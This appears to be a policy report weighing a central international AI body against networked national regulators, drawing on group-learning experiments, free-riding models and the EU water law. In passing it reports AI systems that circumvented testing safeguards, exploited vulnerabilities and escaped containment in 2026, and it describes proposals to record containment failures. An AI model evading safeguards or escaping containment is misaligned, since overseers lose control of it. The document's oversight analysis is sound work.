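Regulators have to learn from smaller failures and near misses because they cannot wait for several catastrophes to compare. These smaller incidents may be rare in any one country. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has noted that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

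Suppose an unusual kind of escape happens once a year in each of eight countries, at evenly spaced times, and investigators recognize a pattern only after three similar cases. A national office would need three years to see it. An office receiving reports from all eight countries would see it in under five months.

That office would not need the power to make rules, and eight national offices could get the same result by copying their reports into a shared register. But developers have good reasons to keep embarrassing failures to themselves, so a voluntary register would tend to miss the cases that matter most. Reporting therefore needs to be mandatory, and national laws could make it so if enough governments passed them.

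*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarizes discussions at a workshop, also envisages institutions that collect incident reports and data on how people use models, and use them to trigger reviews. The revision cycle would then start when something went wrong, without waiting for the next scheduled meeting.

A central body could also pool expertise. Few people know how to both attack a computer network and evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies can usually outbid governments for those who do. If thirty governments hire two each, they may get thirty weak teams, whereas one body could have all sixty work together. Cihon and colleagues list efficiency as a consideration in favor of centralization.

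Some of these specialists could study what models may be able to do in a year or two. This could matter more for speed than any improvement in the negotiations, because a rule that takes two years to negotiate is ready on time if somebody starts work on it two years before the capability appears.

However, a single assessment staff has no rival to correct it, and governments may pressure it. Participants in the risk-modeling workshop saw the appeal of copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. But they warned that its consensus procedure had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of the risk. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present their systems as safe.

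The remaining advantage of a central body is that it might reduce forum shopping, in which a government or company takes its case to whichever organization is likely to treat it best. If only one body set testing rules, a developer that disliked a rule could not turn to a more lenient one. Cihon and colleagues agree that a well-designed central body might deter this, but add that forum shopping can be beneficial.

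The landmine ban illustrates the benefit. In October 1996, after disappointing UN talks, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside those talks, and they signed a treaty in Ottawa 14 months later. Leaving the slow forum produced a binding rule quickly, but the United States, Russia and China, among the states whose compliance mattered most, stayed out. Supporters of a central AI body fear the same outcome.

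### Slow creation and brittle institutions

The main reply to the whole argument comes from Cihon and colleagues, who say that a central body takes a long time to create and may then be hard to change. They cite the eleven years between the start of the Kyoto negotiations and the protocol's entry into force, and the rounds of tariff negotiations that began after the Second World War. The first round, in 1947, took 8 months, while the Uruguay Round, which opened in 1986, took 91 months.

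The two rounds differed in size and scope. About twenty governments took part in the first and more than 120 in the later one, which also covered services and intellectual property. But a global AI body would resemble the later round in both respects, because it would have many members and deal with a subject that touches most of the economy.

A central body cannot revise rules until it has been set up. Suppose the one from the earlier example took as long to set up as the Kyoto Protocol, or 132 months. It would then need 34 months to turn its first lesson into universal compliance, and would finish in month 166. The network needs 43 months per lesson, so it would be faster for every problem that arose in the first 123 months, or just over ten years. Once the central body was set up, it would save nine months on each new lesson.

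Governments could keep the network running while they negotiated, so they would not lose its lessons during the long time it takes to create a central body. The delay might still reduce safety somewhat if legislators put off national rules because they expected international ones. The calculation also assumes that the negotiations succeed.

Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central regime will be brittle, so that a shock or a determined opponent could disable most of it at once. In December 2019, for example, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization became unable to hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. In a network, an obstructive member can paralyze one forum while the others keep working.

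Path dependence is a related problem. Early choices tend to shape later ones because people build careers, procedures and investments around them. If governments had founded an AI body in 2023, they might well have defined its powers by training compute, which soon became a poor guide to what models can do. To correct the charter, members might have needed the consent of governments whose companies had benefited from this mismatch.

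But Cihon and colleagues say that whether a central body is brittle depends on its design, and they name several remedies. Under a sunset clause, a rule or an institution expires unless its members renew it. The members can also agree in advance to renegotiate the terms at fixed intervals, or they can expand the body in modules, for instance by starting with an incident register and adding powers over testing once the register works.

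*Who Can Say No?* proposes an independent body that would judge AI developers' public answers about who controls their projects. The body could expose a developer that went ahead without an adequate answer, but it could not stop the project. Under an unusually strict sunset clause, it would dissolve and say so if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years.

These remedies have drawbacks. A sunset clause lets a member end a useful rule by refusing to renew it, and every renegotiation gives members a chance to reopen old bargains. A modular body could start work much sooner than a complete one, but it would lack authority over the holdouts in its first years, and that authority was the reason for having a central body. Some older treaty bodies have found quicker ways to amend technical rules. These would make revision easier but would not get reluctant governments to join.

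### Proposals for a central body in late 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most prominent recent appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens with the benefits of AI, then refers to capable systems that have recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

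Counts of the signatories differ. The launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two leaders from Finland and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission.

Germany, Spain and the Netherlands were on the launch list, but France was not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed either, and cautioned that not signing does not necessarily mean opposition. By 2 November the number of countries had grown to about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

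The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent audits, and governments to coordinate common standards and report serious incidents jointly. Stubb also encouraged UN members to work towards international bodies that could set standards, monitor verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, summarizes this slightly differently, saying that UN members would only examine whether to create such an institution, which would summon states that overstep agreed limits.

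A meeting triggered by a capability threshold could begin a revision of the rules before anyone is harmed, while summoning an offending state is a way to enforce existing rules. Neither would let the body impose a revised rule on a government that rejected it.

Eriksen also interviewed two critics. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, said that a signature from Støre or another leader does not control what an American company develops. The law professor Malcolm Langford pointed out that the appeal contains no treaty, obligation or sanctions, and called it a promise to make rules. The signatories have agreed that they want a decision on common rules, but they have not yet decided on the rules or made them binding.

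On 13 October a group of researchers made a narrower request in a letter. As Riehl describes it, they want an international body to standardize how developers contain AI models and to record every containment failure. Developers would have to report these failures, and the public would eventually learn of them. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* reports 420 signatories from more than thirty countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

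Of these proposals, the researchers' appeal best fits the argument about catastrophic risk. It focuses central authority on containment, where a failed experiment can hurt outsiders, and the reports would show whether the containment rules were working. It is less clear whether the body could compel anyone. Reuters (2026), in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, used the word "enforce", but writing standards and keeping a register do not by themselves give a body power over a developer that ignores them.

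Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a broader "technology stability board", which would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and handle incident reports. An older proposal would give a central body authority in stages. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduced a statement in which leading scientists from East and West recommended a body that would first bring national AI safety authorities together. The body would also ensure that states adopt minimum preparedness measures, including model registration and tripwires, and could later set standards itself.

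Seven weeks after the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, a smaller group of governments took a more networked approach. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Finland, Norway, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They declared that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build on existing networks, such as the one linking government testing institutes. They also saw value in strengthening existing incident-reporting arrangements, so that they classify incidents the same way and share information on serious ones promptly, but they left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

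The Paris group brought in several leading developers and three large economies that had stayed out of the earlier appeal in September, but it did not take up the idea of an international standard-setting institution. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### Waiting for a crisis or scheduling reviews

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that any of these appeals will soon produce a strong central body. It holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. Governments created the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second.

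If this is right, the argument for a central body has a serious timing problem. Its supporters want the body so that governments can act before a catastrophe, but governments may be willing to create it only after one. The escapes of summer 2026 helped produce declarations within months but no treaty, so the shock was apparently too small. A larger one might not produce a treaty either. *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites climate change as a warning, because action remains difficult even though scientists broadly agree about the problem.

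Two wars are a small sample, and governments have founded many bodies with narrower powers without a comparable disaster. The claim is more convincing for an institution that could overrule major powers than for a register of incidents or a technical standards office. Governments could also draft containment rules before a crisis and test them in a few countries, so they would not start from nothing when the political opportunity came.

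*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) proposes a way to keep rules current without a global legislature. It recommends regular reviews of AI safety standards, combined with mutual recognition, to deal with slow rule-making and rules that differ between countries. Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's approval as equivalent to its own, so a developer that has passed the tests in one member country need not repeat them in another.

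This could speed up adoption, because a regulator that could not yet run the tests itself could rely on ones another member had already updated. However, the framework's link between scientific assessment and policy is modeled on the IPCC, which usually takes five years or more to complete a full assessment. Reviewers of AI would have to work many times faster, and they would still face the political pressure that worried participants in the risk-modeling workshop.

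Mutual recognition also creates its own weakest link. If one member approved models carelessly, those models could be sold in every other member's market. The others would need the power to suspend recognition and the will to use it against a country with an important AI industry.

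## Formal models and laboratory experiments on group learning

Since the early 1950s, researchers have studied how the links between people affect a group's problem-solving, at first in small laboratory groups and later also with computer models. Linked groups often learn quickly, but if the members copy one another too readily, the whole group can settle on a mediocre solution and stop looking. This risk complicates an assumption that both sides of the argument tend to make, that several linked bodies will find a better rule sooner than one body working alone.

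### Why slow conformity can raise final knowledge

Any group looking for a better rule has to divide its effort between exploration (searching for new solutions) and exploitation (using the best solution it already knows). A regulator who tries a new safety test every month never gets much use out of a good one, but if they keep the first workable test, they may miss one that catches twice as many problems. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, point out that members of a group explore mostly by trying things for themselves and exploit known solutions mostly by imitating each other.

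The organization theorist James March modeled this trade-off in 1991. As Jo (2024) describes it in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, the model represents reality as many yes-or-no facts. For each fact, every member of an organization either holds a belief or has no opinion. The organization's rules and norms form a shared code, which also contains beliefs about these facts. In every period, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability. In the same period, the organization identifies the members whose beliefs are closer to reality than the code is, and with another fixed probability it changes each entry in the code to the prevailing view among them.

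March found that organizations end up knowing more when their members conform slowly. Jo shows why with an exact formula for a simplified version, in which there is only one yes-or-no question. Suppose the code starts out wrong and only one member has the right answer. In each period, that member conforms to the code with probability *p*, and the organization corrects the code with probability *q*. Three things can happen:

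- The organization corrects the code, with probability *q*, and everyone eventually learns the right answer.
- The member conforms and nobody corrects the code, with probability *p*(1 − *q*). The right answer is then lost for good.
- Neither happens, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the next period starts from the same position.

The chance that everyone ends up right is therefore

*q* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = *q* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

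If *q* is 0.5, everyone ends up right 91% of the time when conformity is slow (*p* = 0.1), but only 53% of the time when it is fast (*p* = 0.9). Slow conformity helps because the one member who is right is more likely to hold out until the organization learns from them.

Slow conformity helps an organization find the right answer, but it also means that every member takes longer to adopt it. Once the code is right, a member who still has the wrong answer takes 1/*p* periods on average to switch, which is ten periods for the slow conformers and just over one for the fast ones.

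A mixture of fast and slow members does better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Jo's formula for two members who start out right, again with *q* at 0.5, gives a 76% chance of success if both conform with probability 0.5, but 91% if one conforms with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. A few stubborn members are enough to preserve a good idea. In an international regime, however, the stubborn governments may also delay universal compliance.

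In another version of the model, March also let reality change and newcomers replace some of the members. A moderate rate of turnover could then be best, because newcomers bring beliefs they did not learn from the code. This version is closer to AI, where an answer that was right last year may now be wrong.

Members of March's organization learn from one another only through the code, so the model looks more like a centralized regime than a network. It suggests that a central AI body should collect dissenting results before pressing its members to conform. But March assumes that the organization can tell which members know best, which regulators usually cannot do without peer review.

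### Simulated agents on a rugged landscape

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated group members who copy one another directly as they search a rugged landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is that solution's score. Each solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions. As *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) explains for a similar model of 100 firms, each decision contributes a value that depends on its own setting and on *K* other decisions, and the score is the average of these values. The landscape has a single peak when *K* is zero and more local peaks as *K* rises.

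Rules for testing AI models might well have this structure. Outside auditors may be useful only if developers give them access to the model's internals, and access may be too risky unless the auditors have secure facilities. A regulator who tried auditors, access or secure facilities alone would see no improvement, and might conclude that the existing rule was the best available when it was only a local peak.

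Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, describe the original design, in which 100 agents explore by flipping one random decision or exploit by copying a network neighbor with a better score. The networks differ in efficiency, which depends on the average number of steps between two agents. All agents are one step apart in a fully connected network, but in a line, where agents see only those next to them, information must pass through 98 agents to get from one end to the other.

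Lazer and Friedman found that efficient networks did better in the short run and worse in the long run. In a fully connected network, all the agents quickly copy whoever has the best early solution. The average score jumps, but a hundred agents are now searching around the same solution, and they all get stuck at the same local optimum. In an inefficient network, good solutions spread slowly enough for distant agents to keep improving their own, some of which turn out to be better.

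The result holds only for problems of intermediate difficulty, according to Herrmann and colleagues. They compared the line with the fully connected network at 20 levels of ruggedness, running the model 100 times on each of 100 landscapes per level, and counted how often at least one agent found the best solution. The line did better in the long run at intermediate levels. The shape of the network hardly mattered on very easy problems, because the agents found the best solution anyway, or on very hard ones, because other agents' solutions were little guide to where the best one lay. The researchers found the same pattern when the agents had to plan the shortest route through a set of cities.

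Regulators in a network therefore have little to gain from slow communication when the question is simple. If they only need to know which of three labels for AI-generated images people notice most, they should share the answer immediately.

### Human groups that did better in efficient networks

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the prediction on people in 2012 and found the opposite. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the design and reanalyzes the data. Groups of 16 people played a game about drilling for oil. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose a point on a map, then saw their own earnings and where three neighbors had drilled and what they had earned. Each group played on eight networks. Every player had three neighbors in all eight, so everyone saw the same number of other players' results,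 but the average distance between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps.

Groups in the more efficient networks earned more. In the 232 games that He and colleagues reanalyzed, each additional step of average distance went with an average payoff 4.65 points lower, a difference of nearly 8 points between the most and least efficient networks. This evidence is weaker than 232 games would normally provide, because there were only eight networks. When He and colleagues averaged the games on each network and compared the eight averages, the slope was the same but no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

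The measure of success also matters. Mason and Watts found no significant difference in how often groups discovered the best point on the map, as Herrmann and colleagues note. Earnings accumulate from the first round, so they favor groups that find a fairly good point early, and Lazer and Friedman had also found that efficient networks do better early. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest, although Mason and Watts saw no sign that the inefficient groups would overtake the others.

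Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, then ran an experiment that followed Lazer and Friedman's assumptions more closely. They gave 180 data scientists and statisticians hard modeling problems, such as choosing which of 14 variables to use to predict a large company's weekly sales, which allows 16,384 possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups of ten (twenty in one trial) worked on the same problem for 15 rounds from the same starting solutions. One group was fully connected and saw the four best solutions on a leaderboard, while participants in the other saw only the solutions of four neighbors. Participants could change one variable at a time or copy somebody else's model, and the system undid any change that made a model worse.

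After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the less connected groups. By the end, the less connected groups were ahead in all eight trials, with a best solution that was 20% better on average. If the type of network made no difference, the chance of all eight trials going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. The less connected groups found the best possible solution in four trials, while the fully connected groups never did.

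In the fully connected groups, 64% of participants copied the leading solution right away, so most of their later experiments were variations on it. The less connected groups ran about as many experiments but from more varied starting points, and discovered 36% more distinct solutions.

By the eighth round, 58% of the people in the less connected groups had a better solution than anyone in the matching connected group. If each round stood for an annual review of AI rules, that would take eight years. A regulator who needed a tolerable rule within the first year or so would have been better off in the connected group.

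### Discoveries that combine separate lines of work

In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd used a different kind of puzzle, in which new discoveries build on earlier ones. As *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* (Moser and Smaldino, 2023) describes it, players start with six ingredients and mix them into more powerful ones. The mixtures lie on two separate paths, and the most powerful ingredient requires the last discovery from each. A group that makes early progress on one path tends to keep using its new ingredients and neglect the other path.

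In some of the six-member groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after each round. In the others, members worked in three pairs and swapped partners twice during the experiment, as *Collective minds* describes. Only these partly connected groups reached the ends of both paths and combined them. The pairs knew little enough about one another's work to follow different paths, and the swaps then brought their results together.

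The swaps were as important as the separation. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports modeling work in which an intermediate level of connection was best, because groups with too many connections lose their variety and groups with too few never combine what they know. AI regulators who exchange nothing would have too few connections, and might hold all the parts of a good rule between them without any of them knowing it.

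Moser and Smaldino simulated the puzzle and found that large populations made the final discovery sooner than small ones. Large populations needed about the same total number of mixtures but were faster because more pairs were working at once. Whatever helped a population make the discovery sooner also widened the gap between its best and worst performers at the moment of the breakthrough, though the worst performers caught up as the discovery spread. On this model, a regime built to find better rules quickly would start the later stages of the revision cycle with some of its members further behind.

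### How copying explains the disagreement

Much of the disagreement stems from how people use the information they get. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated groups of 100 agents on ten networks, including those from the Lazer-Friedman and Mason-Watts studies. Each agent looked at a few contacts and considered either their highest-scoring solution or their most common one, depending on the group. Agents switched only if that solution scored higher than their own, and otherwise tried changing one decision at random.

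When agents copied the top scorer, inefficient networks performed better, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but when agents copied the most common solution, efficient networks performed better, as Mason and Watts had found. Several agents have to adopt a solution before it becomes common, so copying the most common one slows premature consensus even when everybody is well connected. The people in the drilling game seem to have copied this way, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a choice that two or three of their neighbors shared.

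This explanation raises a problem for peer review. If reviewers urged countries to imitate the best performer every few months, a close network of regulators could converge too early on a rugged problem. Waiting until a rule had worked in several countries would be safer but slower.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, offer another explanation. Most models let agents use their connections only to copy, whereas real colleagues also give advice. In their simulation, each of 16 agents has one of 100 skills, which lets it see certain improvements that others miss. An agent that collaborates keeps its current solution and learns which improvements its neighbors can see. When the agents only copied, they did better in a line than in a fully connected network, and the best solution they found was worse than if they had all worked alone. When they only collaborated, they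 did better in the fully connected network.

The agents did best when they collaborated first and copied later. Collaboration helped one agent find an excellent solution, and in a fully connected network a single round of copying then brought all the agents to the same level. Even one round of collaboration before the copying was enough for the fully connected network to outperform the line network.

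For AI regulators, whether they copy each other's tests or help improve them may matter more than how many connections they have. If the Japanese institute adopts the British institute's cyber test, the two end up with one test when they could have had two. If the British experts instead help their Japanese colleagues fix a flaw in the Japanese test, both tests survive and both may improve.

### Why governments may wait for others to experiment

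Participants in these experiments risked very little by trying something new, but a government that tries a new rule has to pay for it, and the officials responsible may lose their jobs if it fails. American lawyers often call the states laboratories of democracy, after a 1932 opinion in which Justice Louis Brandeis praised their freedom to try things without risk to the rest of the country. In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), the economist and legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman explained why states might not experiment. If a trial succeeds, other states can copy it for free, and if it fails, only the politicians who tried it take the blame. Politicians who want to be reelected therefore have good reason to wait for another state to go first, which economists call free-riding.

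Suppose a trial costs $10 million and its lesson is worth $3 million to each of ten governments. The lesson is worth $30 million to them together, so the trial is worth running. But any government that ran it alone would lose $7 million. A central body that counted the benefits to all ten would run it.

This seems to suggest that central governments should innovate more, but Koleman Strumpf showed in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) that decentralization can, depending on the circumstances, yield more innovation despite free-riding. An important factor is how much the governments differ. If ten governments face nearly identical problems, each can use the others' results and is strongly tempted to wait. If their problems differ, another government's result is a poor substitute for running their own trial, so more of them experiment. A central body that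 tries one uniform policy also learns less about places where that policy fits badly.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, models districts with different preferences that choose whether to try a policy and which one to try. It would be best for everybody if they tried fairly similar policies, because they could then use one another's results. But when districts decide for themselves, they choose policies that are too far apart, so that their neighbors learn little from them and cannot free-ride so easily.

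As a remedy, Callander and Harstad propose letting the districts experiment separately before the central government harmonizes policy. This creates a tournament in which each district wants its own policy to become the common one, so it has a reason to experiment and to choose a policy the others would accept. Harmonizing at the start, or never harmonizing, would remove this incentive. Under the right conditions, this sequence beats both permanent decentralization and immediate central control.

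The sequence resembles the advice from the group experiments to keep trying several approaches before everyone adopts one. But the prize motivates districts only if they believe the center will eventually choose a policy and enforce it. An AI network that promised to harmonize "when appropriate" would give its members little incentive.

Publishing results can also discourage experiments. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) analyzes players who can see what others try but not how it turns out. In the model, they always experiment more than players whose results are public, and sometimes more than is worthwhile. A regime that makes every government publish its results learns more from each trial but may have fewer trials to learn from. The experimentalists' penalty default could help if it fell on governments that ran no trials as well as on those that hid their results.

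The severity of free-riding depends on the penalty for staying out. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control* (2021) simulates states that choose how strictly to fight an epidemic and can benefit from their neighbors' efforts. Free-riding between states appeared mainly when the penalty for ignoring the higher government's policy was almost zero and the states began with very different infection rates, such as 10% and 80%. In some settings, even a slight inclination to comply made it practically disappear. Governments that free-ride on information rather than protection may behave differently, but the result suggests that a weak central incentive can sometimes be enough to prevent free-riding.

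### An illustration with ten governments

In a hypothetical example of how discovery and adoption combine, ten governments each run one trial to find a remedy. Each trial succeeds with probability *s* = 0.2 in any given year, independently of the other trials and of earlier years.

The average waiting time is the sum, over all years, of the chance that the wait is not yet over. For one trial, the chance of still having no success after *t* years is (1 − *s*)ᵗ. Adding this up over *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives 1/*s*, or 5 years. All ten trials fail in the same year with probability (1 − *s*)¹⁰ = 0.107, so the wait for the first success is

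1 / [1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰] = 1 / 0.893 ≈ 1.1 years

The other nine governments then have to adopt the remedy. Each that has not yet done so adopts it with probability *a* = 0.5 per year. After *t* years, a particular government has adopted it with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵗ, and all nine have done so with that probability raised to the ninth power. The average wait for the last of them is therefore the sum, over *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

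1 − [1 − (1 − *a*)ᵗ]⁹

The terms of the sum are 1, 0.998, 0.925, 0.699, 0.441 and so on, and they add up to about 4.6. The network reaches universal adoption after 1.1 + 4.6 = 5.7 years on average.

A central body needs two years to make a successful remedy binding, after which everybody complies. If it runs one trial, the whole process takes 5 + 2 = 7 years, which is slower than the network. If it runs ten trials, the process takes only 1.1 + 2 = 3.1 years, which is much faster than the network.

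| Regime | Discovery (years) | Adoption or binding (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, ten independent trials, *a* = 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Network, ten independent trials, *a* = 0.2 | 1.1 | 13.2 | 14.3 |
| Network, ten trials worth only two, *a* = 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Central body, one trial | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Central body, ten independent trials | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
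| Central body, ten trials worth only two | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

### The assumptions that decide the ranking

The adoption probability has the largest effect. If *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the network needs about 14 years, twice as long as a central body with a single trial. The two take equally long when *a* is about 0.41. One reluctant government can be enough to make the network slower than the central body. If its own adoption probability is 0.1, it takes ten years on average to adopt the remedy, however likely the others are to adopt it.

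A constant probability is also not very realistic. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) uses features of a policy's early adopters, such as their wealth and ideology, to forecast how fast and how far the policy will spread, so the same value of *a* would not suit every policy.

The network's quick discovery depends on independent trials. If all the governments hire the same consultants or copy the same draft law, their trials tend to fail together. If ten trials are so similar that they are worth only two independent ones, the chance of a success each year is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the first success takes 2.8 years on average. The network then takes 7.4 years in total, slower than even the central body with one trial. The total is also 7.4 years if eight of the ten governments free-ride by waiting for the other two to experiment.

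He and colleagues found correlated trials when they repeated the oil-drilling game with groups of 16 AI agents, all running the same open-weight OpenAI model. The agents drilled at the exact center of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves, so in the first round 16 agents learned about as much as one. Adding a sentence that told the agents to choose their first point at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network made a difference of less than 3 points. Governments that use the same AI model to draft their rules or design their tests could run into the same problem.

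The other important assumption is that only a network runs many trials. If a central body orders ten pilot projects that are as good and as independent as the network's trials, discovery takes equally long in both regimes. They then differ only in how long adoption takes, which is two years for the binding procedure and 4.6 years for the slowest government in the network. The network would be faster only if the binding procedure took longer than that, or if *a* were above about 0.85. Pilots designed by one staff are likely to resemble one another, as experimentalists would point out, but in this example the central body would still be ahead, at 4.8 years, even if its pilots were worth only two independent trials.

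Adding governments can slow a network down. With everything else unchanged, a network of five would take about 5.0 years and a network of twenty about 6.6, though the smaller network would protect fewer countries. Discovery takes at least a year in this example, so the extra trials soon stop making up for the delay from the extra laggards.

All these totals measure the time until the last government adopts the remedy, which is the right measure for a weakest-link risk. For other risks the average time may matter more, and the network does better on that measure. With *a* at 0.5, governments in the network, counting the discoverer, get the remedy an average of 1.8 years after the discovery, compared with 2 years under the binding procedure. Even with *a* at 0.2, the network's average is 5.6 years in all, which is shorter than under a central body with one trial.

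### From puzzle solvers to rival states

Controlled experiments are good at isolating a mechanism. Brackbill and Centola gave both groups in each pair the same problem and starting solutions, which nobody can do with two treaty regimes. Their participants were skilled and had strong incentives to improve, yet they converged too early when they could all see the leaders. Regulators who cooperate well could make the same mistake, so a regime cannot avoid it merely by choosing cooperative members.

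The participants also agreed on what counted as success. A well worth 80 points to one player was worth 80 to all of them, and the score appeared on the screen as soon as somebody drilled. Governments have no shared measure like this. A ban on downloading the most capable models might look excellent to a country with no AI industry and ruinous to one whose companies depend on giving their models away. Those countries could accept every figure from the same trial and still disagree about whether to adopt the ban. Governments can also report their results selectively, which the players in the drilling game could not.

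Copying took a single round and carried no penalty. Players did not need a parliament's approval to adopt a better solution, and they lost no advantage over a rival by adopting it. The laboratory groups also had no authority that could order a member to switch. The experiments varied who saw whose results, so they are informative about detecting problems and comparing remedies, but they did not compare a network with a central body that can bind its members. Callander and Harstad do include such a body, but their districts belong to a federation whose central government can already impose a common policy. States that compete over AI have no such government. The probability that one of them will adopt a rule its rival discovered has to be estimated from what governments have done, because no simulation can supply a realistic value.

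## Field studies of peer review and policy copying

Governments have compared their results on rivers, power grids, fisheries and banking for decades, and the dates of their rule changes roughly show how fast they learn. In several cases, somebody found a better method or noticed a new problem fairly early, but agreeing on a common binding rule took many more years.

Most of the detailed case studies come from supporters of the experimentalist theory. Sabel and Zeitlin used the EU's water law to illustrate experimentalist regulation, and De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, used the protection of dolphins from tuna nets as one of three examples. Because these cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, their successes can't show how often experimentalist regimes succeed. De Búrca and colleagues thought it might be too early to judge some of the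 regimes, and Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, said it was unclear how well the newer ones would function. There is now more than a decade of further evidence.

### European rivers and a slow list of pollutants

The EU's Water Framework Directive took effect in December 2000. It requires member states to bring their rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater into good condition, but gives them considerable freedom in how they do it. According to the European Commission's *Water Framework Directive*, an overview of the law, the member states, Norway and the Commission agreed on a Common Implementation Strategy five months after it took effect, under which working groups write shared guidance on technical problems. Each government draws up plans for its river basins every six years, and the Commission assesses the plans and recommends improvements.

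The network formed quickly, but its effect on the condition of the water is less clear. In the European Commission's 2025 implementation report on the water law, 39.5% of surface waters appear to be in good ecological condition, compared with 39.1% in the same countries one planning round earlier. Most member states do not expect all their waters to reach the goal by the 2027 deadline.

These figures may understate what governments learned. Monitoring now covers more places and substances, so it has uncovered previously unmeasured pollution. A river also counts as good only if every element of its condition is at least good, which hides partial improvements. Still, the governments had less to compare than the theory assumes. The third round of river basin plans was due in March 2022, and 18 months later the Commission still had none from seven of the 27 countries. It took legal action over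 the late plans. More than two decades after the law took effect, Lithuania, Denmark and Estonia did not know the chemical condition of more than 80% of their surface waters.

The EU-wide list of surface water pollutants gives a clearer measure of speed. Legislators drew up the first list in 2001, set common limits for the substances in 2008 and added 12 substances in 2013. The law calls for a review every six years, but the next revision did not come until March 2026, more than 12 years after the last. The Commission had proposed it in October 2022, so the decision alone took almost three and a half years. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 23 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement on revision of priority substances*. The member states adopted their formal position on 17 February 2026, according to the Council of the European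 Union's *Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026).

Some of the evidence for the revision came from voluntary monitoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026) explains in its preamble that this monitoring had revealed a problem with PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, in groundwater. Laboratories have detected PFAS at more than 70% of the EU's groundwater measuring points. Local initiative helped detect the problem, but it could not impose a common limit.

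The legislators also reduced the local freedom that had made the law a model of experimentalism. Until 2026, member states set their own limits for pollutants of local concern. The legislators concluded that this had led to "sub-optimal results" for comparing countries and protecting the environment. The EU will now agree on common limits with scientific help from the European Chemicals Agency, and countries will apply them wherever the pollutant poses a risk. Governments must also share monitoring data every two or three years, and the Commission may update some technical annexes itself.

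Experimentalists could fairly call this a success, since governments tried different limits, compared the results and revised the rule. But the process took 25 years and led to a more centralized rule.

The EU's highest court changed the rules faster than the legislators did. In 2015, in a dispute over deepening the river Weser, it ruled that a river's condition has deteriorated if any single element drops by one class, even if the overall grade stays the same. National authorities had to apply this interpretation from then on, but the legislators didn't write it into the directive until 2026.

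A regime can also reopen its rules for reasons that have little to do with learning. In December 2025, before the pollutant revision was complete, the Commission announced another revision of the water law to help secure supplies of critical raw materials. Environmental campaigners objected in Living Rivers Europe's *LRE Letter to Water Directors meeting June 2026* (2026) that no evidence or evaluation showed a need for it. They have an interest in keeping the law strict, but an official evaluation in 2019 had also found the water laws broadly fit for purpose.

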